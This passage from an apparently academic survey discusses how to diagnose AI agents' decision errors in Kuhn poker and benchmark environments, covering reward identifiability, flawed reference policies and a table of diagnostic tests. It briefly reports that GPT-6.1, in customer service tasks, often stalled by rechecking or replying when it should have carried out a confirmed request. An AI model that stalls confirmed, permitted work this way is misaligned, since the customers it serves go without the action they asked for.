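Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to that length. The explanation that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed rule is about as simple as any explanation can be, because every explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy. They also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation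 most people would find sensible is more complex, since it must specify each of the agent's biases. They conclude that a researcher needs assumptions about goals or rationality that do not come from the observations.

Researchers usually assume they know the reward. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), for example, recovers people's beliefs from their choices between two options by assuming a known reward for a correct answer. It applies the method to experiments by El-Gamal and Grether in which people never reported their beliefs.

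The reward used in training or the payoffs stated in the instructions make such an assumption reasonable for a game-playing program, but it can still be wrong. In the customer service tasks of Li and colleagues, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer or rechecked a record when the reference answer was to carry out a request the customer had just confirmed. This caution, which a company might prefer, accounted for 80% of its errors in those situations.

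Asking the player for its beliefs removes some of the ambiguity. The player who folds because it gives the Jack a probability of 0.1 will report that probability, if its stated belief is the one it acts on. Varying the payoffs removes more of the ambiguity. If folding loses *f* chips instead of always one, a player who cares only about chips should call when *f* is greater than 2 − 4*p*, because calling is worth 4*p* − 2 on average. The researcher can also offer the same bet on a card from a separate deck and tell the player that the Jack has probability 1/3.

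| Player | Calls in the game if folding costs more than | Takes the bet at known odds if declining costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 1/3, counts chips | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Believes 0.1, counts chips | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Believes 1/3, treats losing 2 chips like losing 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

When folding costs the normal one chip, the last two players both fold. The bet at known odds distinguishes them, but changing the cost of folding does not.

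*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. Choices between prizes that do not depend on the hidden state reveal how an agent values outcomes, and varied bets on the hidden state then reveal the distribution of its beliefs. But the proof assumes that the agent maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, which rules out failures of use. A player that values chips normally but always exaggerates large losses when calculating would look just like the last player in the table.

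The method may also need a lot of data. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents whose beliefs and values were known and tried to recover both from their choices. An error in the estimate of one could be offset by an error in the estimate of the other. Replacing some of the choices with gambles at known odds narrowed the estimates of the agents' values by less than 1% at realistic sample sizes.

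In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) estimated models' goals and planning errors together. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may give little weight to its partner's interests, look only one round ahead, or give less weight to later payoffs. To separate these explanations, they varied the payoffs, the partner and the number of rounds over 500 scenarios in each of three games. They also told the models the partner's rule, so the models did not have to infer it.

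With no instructions about what to value, all three models tested gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff in the games. In standard preference tests, the same models had weighted the partner's payoff about as heavily as their own. A researcher therefore can't assume that preferences measured in one setting apply in a game. The estimates from the games also depend on which planning errors the researchers chose to include.

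### Whether the reference values the moves correctly

The right move can depend on how the opponent will respond, even when the belief about the hidden card is correct. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds the Queen, so the opponent is equally likely to have the Jack or the King. Against an equilibrium opponent, betting loses 1/2 of a chip on average, because the opponent folds the Jack and calls with the King, while checking loses only 1/3. But if the opponent calls every bet and otherwise plays the equilibrium, betting breaks even and checking still loses 1/3. A reference that assumes equilibrium play would score this bet as an error, although it is the better move against this opponent.

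Kingston and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. They valued later play as if both sides followed the equilibrium, even when the opponent was a program that always bet. A model that had learned to exploit that program could therefore score lower for doing so.

The reference can also be too strict. In the three simulated environments, Li and colleagues replayed every action they had marked wrong and calculated how much longer the task would then take. Depending on the system and the environment, 5% to 42% of these actions were as good as the reference. Among the actions marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had made a correct reading, the share was 34% in ALFWorld, 64% in the grid world BabyAI and 96% in the cooking games of TextWorld. Some of these actions may have been lucky if the replay took account of objects that the agent had not yet found, so a reference policy should have only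 the agent's own information. Even so, a large part of the apparent failure of GPT-6.1, the strongest system, came from the scoring.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by scoring decisions that end the game, such as calling with the Queen, or by telling the agent the opponent's script, as Abels and colleagues did. They can also evaluate each move against several plausible opponents and count it as an error only if another move does better against all of them. This leaves fewer decisions to score, but the remaining errors are much harder to dispute.

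### Whether the agent has separate stages

A network may map the game history directly to a move without forming a belief or ranking its options. The division into formation, use and choice would then describe the agent's behavior but not its internal computation.

The standard statistical model of imperfect choice illustrates the difficulty. In this model, the player usually picks the move it values most but sometimes picks another, much as a language model sampling at a nonzero temperature sometimes picks a less likely token.

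Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists and machine learning researchers arrive at this model from different assumptions. Economists assume that the person always picks the best option but has reasons the observer cannot see, while machine learning researchers assume that the agent itself randomises. The model would therefore fit a player's occasional folds with the Queen equally well whether they were slips in action choice or correct responses to something the researcher did not record.

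The pattern of errors sometimes helps show whether a wrong move reflects a failure to use correct beliefs. Fourteen of the fast systems that Li and colleagues tested chose the wrong move in the same 141 situations, despite getting every fact right. Independent slips would almost never coincide like this, so the shared errors must come from something about the situations, which could be their difficulty, a relevant question the test did not ask, or a mistaken reference answer.

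The three-part division is worth keeping if it predicts which intervention will help, whether or not the network has components that match it, and in the generated situations it did. JEV had the relevant facts right in almost all the cases where it made an error, which suggests a failure of use. Organising those facts for it raised its accuracy from 79% to 97%. GPT-6.1's errors mostly followed misread facts, so repeating its own answers back to it should not have helped, and its accuracy barely changed, from 92.8% to 93.1%. It made no errors when given only the correct facts.

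Dividing failures of use more finely also predicted differences between them. Clef mostly erred by acting on irrelevant facts. Removing those facts raised its accuracy by 33 points, compared with 8 for JEV.

In ALFWorld the predictions were less successful. Clef named the next sub-goal correctly 89% of the time but did no better when Li and colleagues added its own answers about the facts and the sub-goal to the prompt. GPT-6.1 named the expected sub-goal only 35% of the time but chose the right action in 95% of situations, so it evidently did not use the researchers' sub-goals to decide. A stage that helps explain one agent's errors may not exist in another, so researchers have to test the division into stages separately for each agent and task.

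### Tests and their rival explanations

| Test | Failure it can detect | Rival explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the stated belief with the posterior | Formation | The agent assumed a different opponent, or acted on a belief it did not state |
| Decode the belief with a probe | Formation | The network stores the belief in a form the probe cannot read |
| Compare the move with the best response to the stated belief | Use or choice | The agent acted on an unstated belief, or has a different goal |
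| Ask for every fact that determines the move | Use or choice | The agent can report the facts but did not have them in view when it chose |
| Put the correct belief in the prompt | Formation if play improves, use or choice if it does not | The added text distracts the agent or hints at the move |
| Compute the best response from the agent's belief in code | Use or choice | Asking for the belief produced a better one than the agent would have formed while playing |
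| Vary the payoffs and add bets at known odds | Use, as distinct from an unusual goal | A consistent miscalculation looks like a preference |
| Steer the decoded belief and watch the move | Use | The network does not use the direction that the probe found |
| Record the agent's ranking just before it moves | Choice | The agent changed its mind, or intended to randomise |
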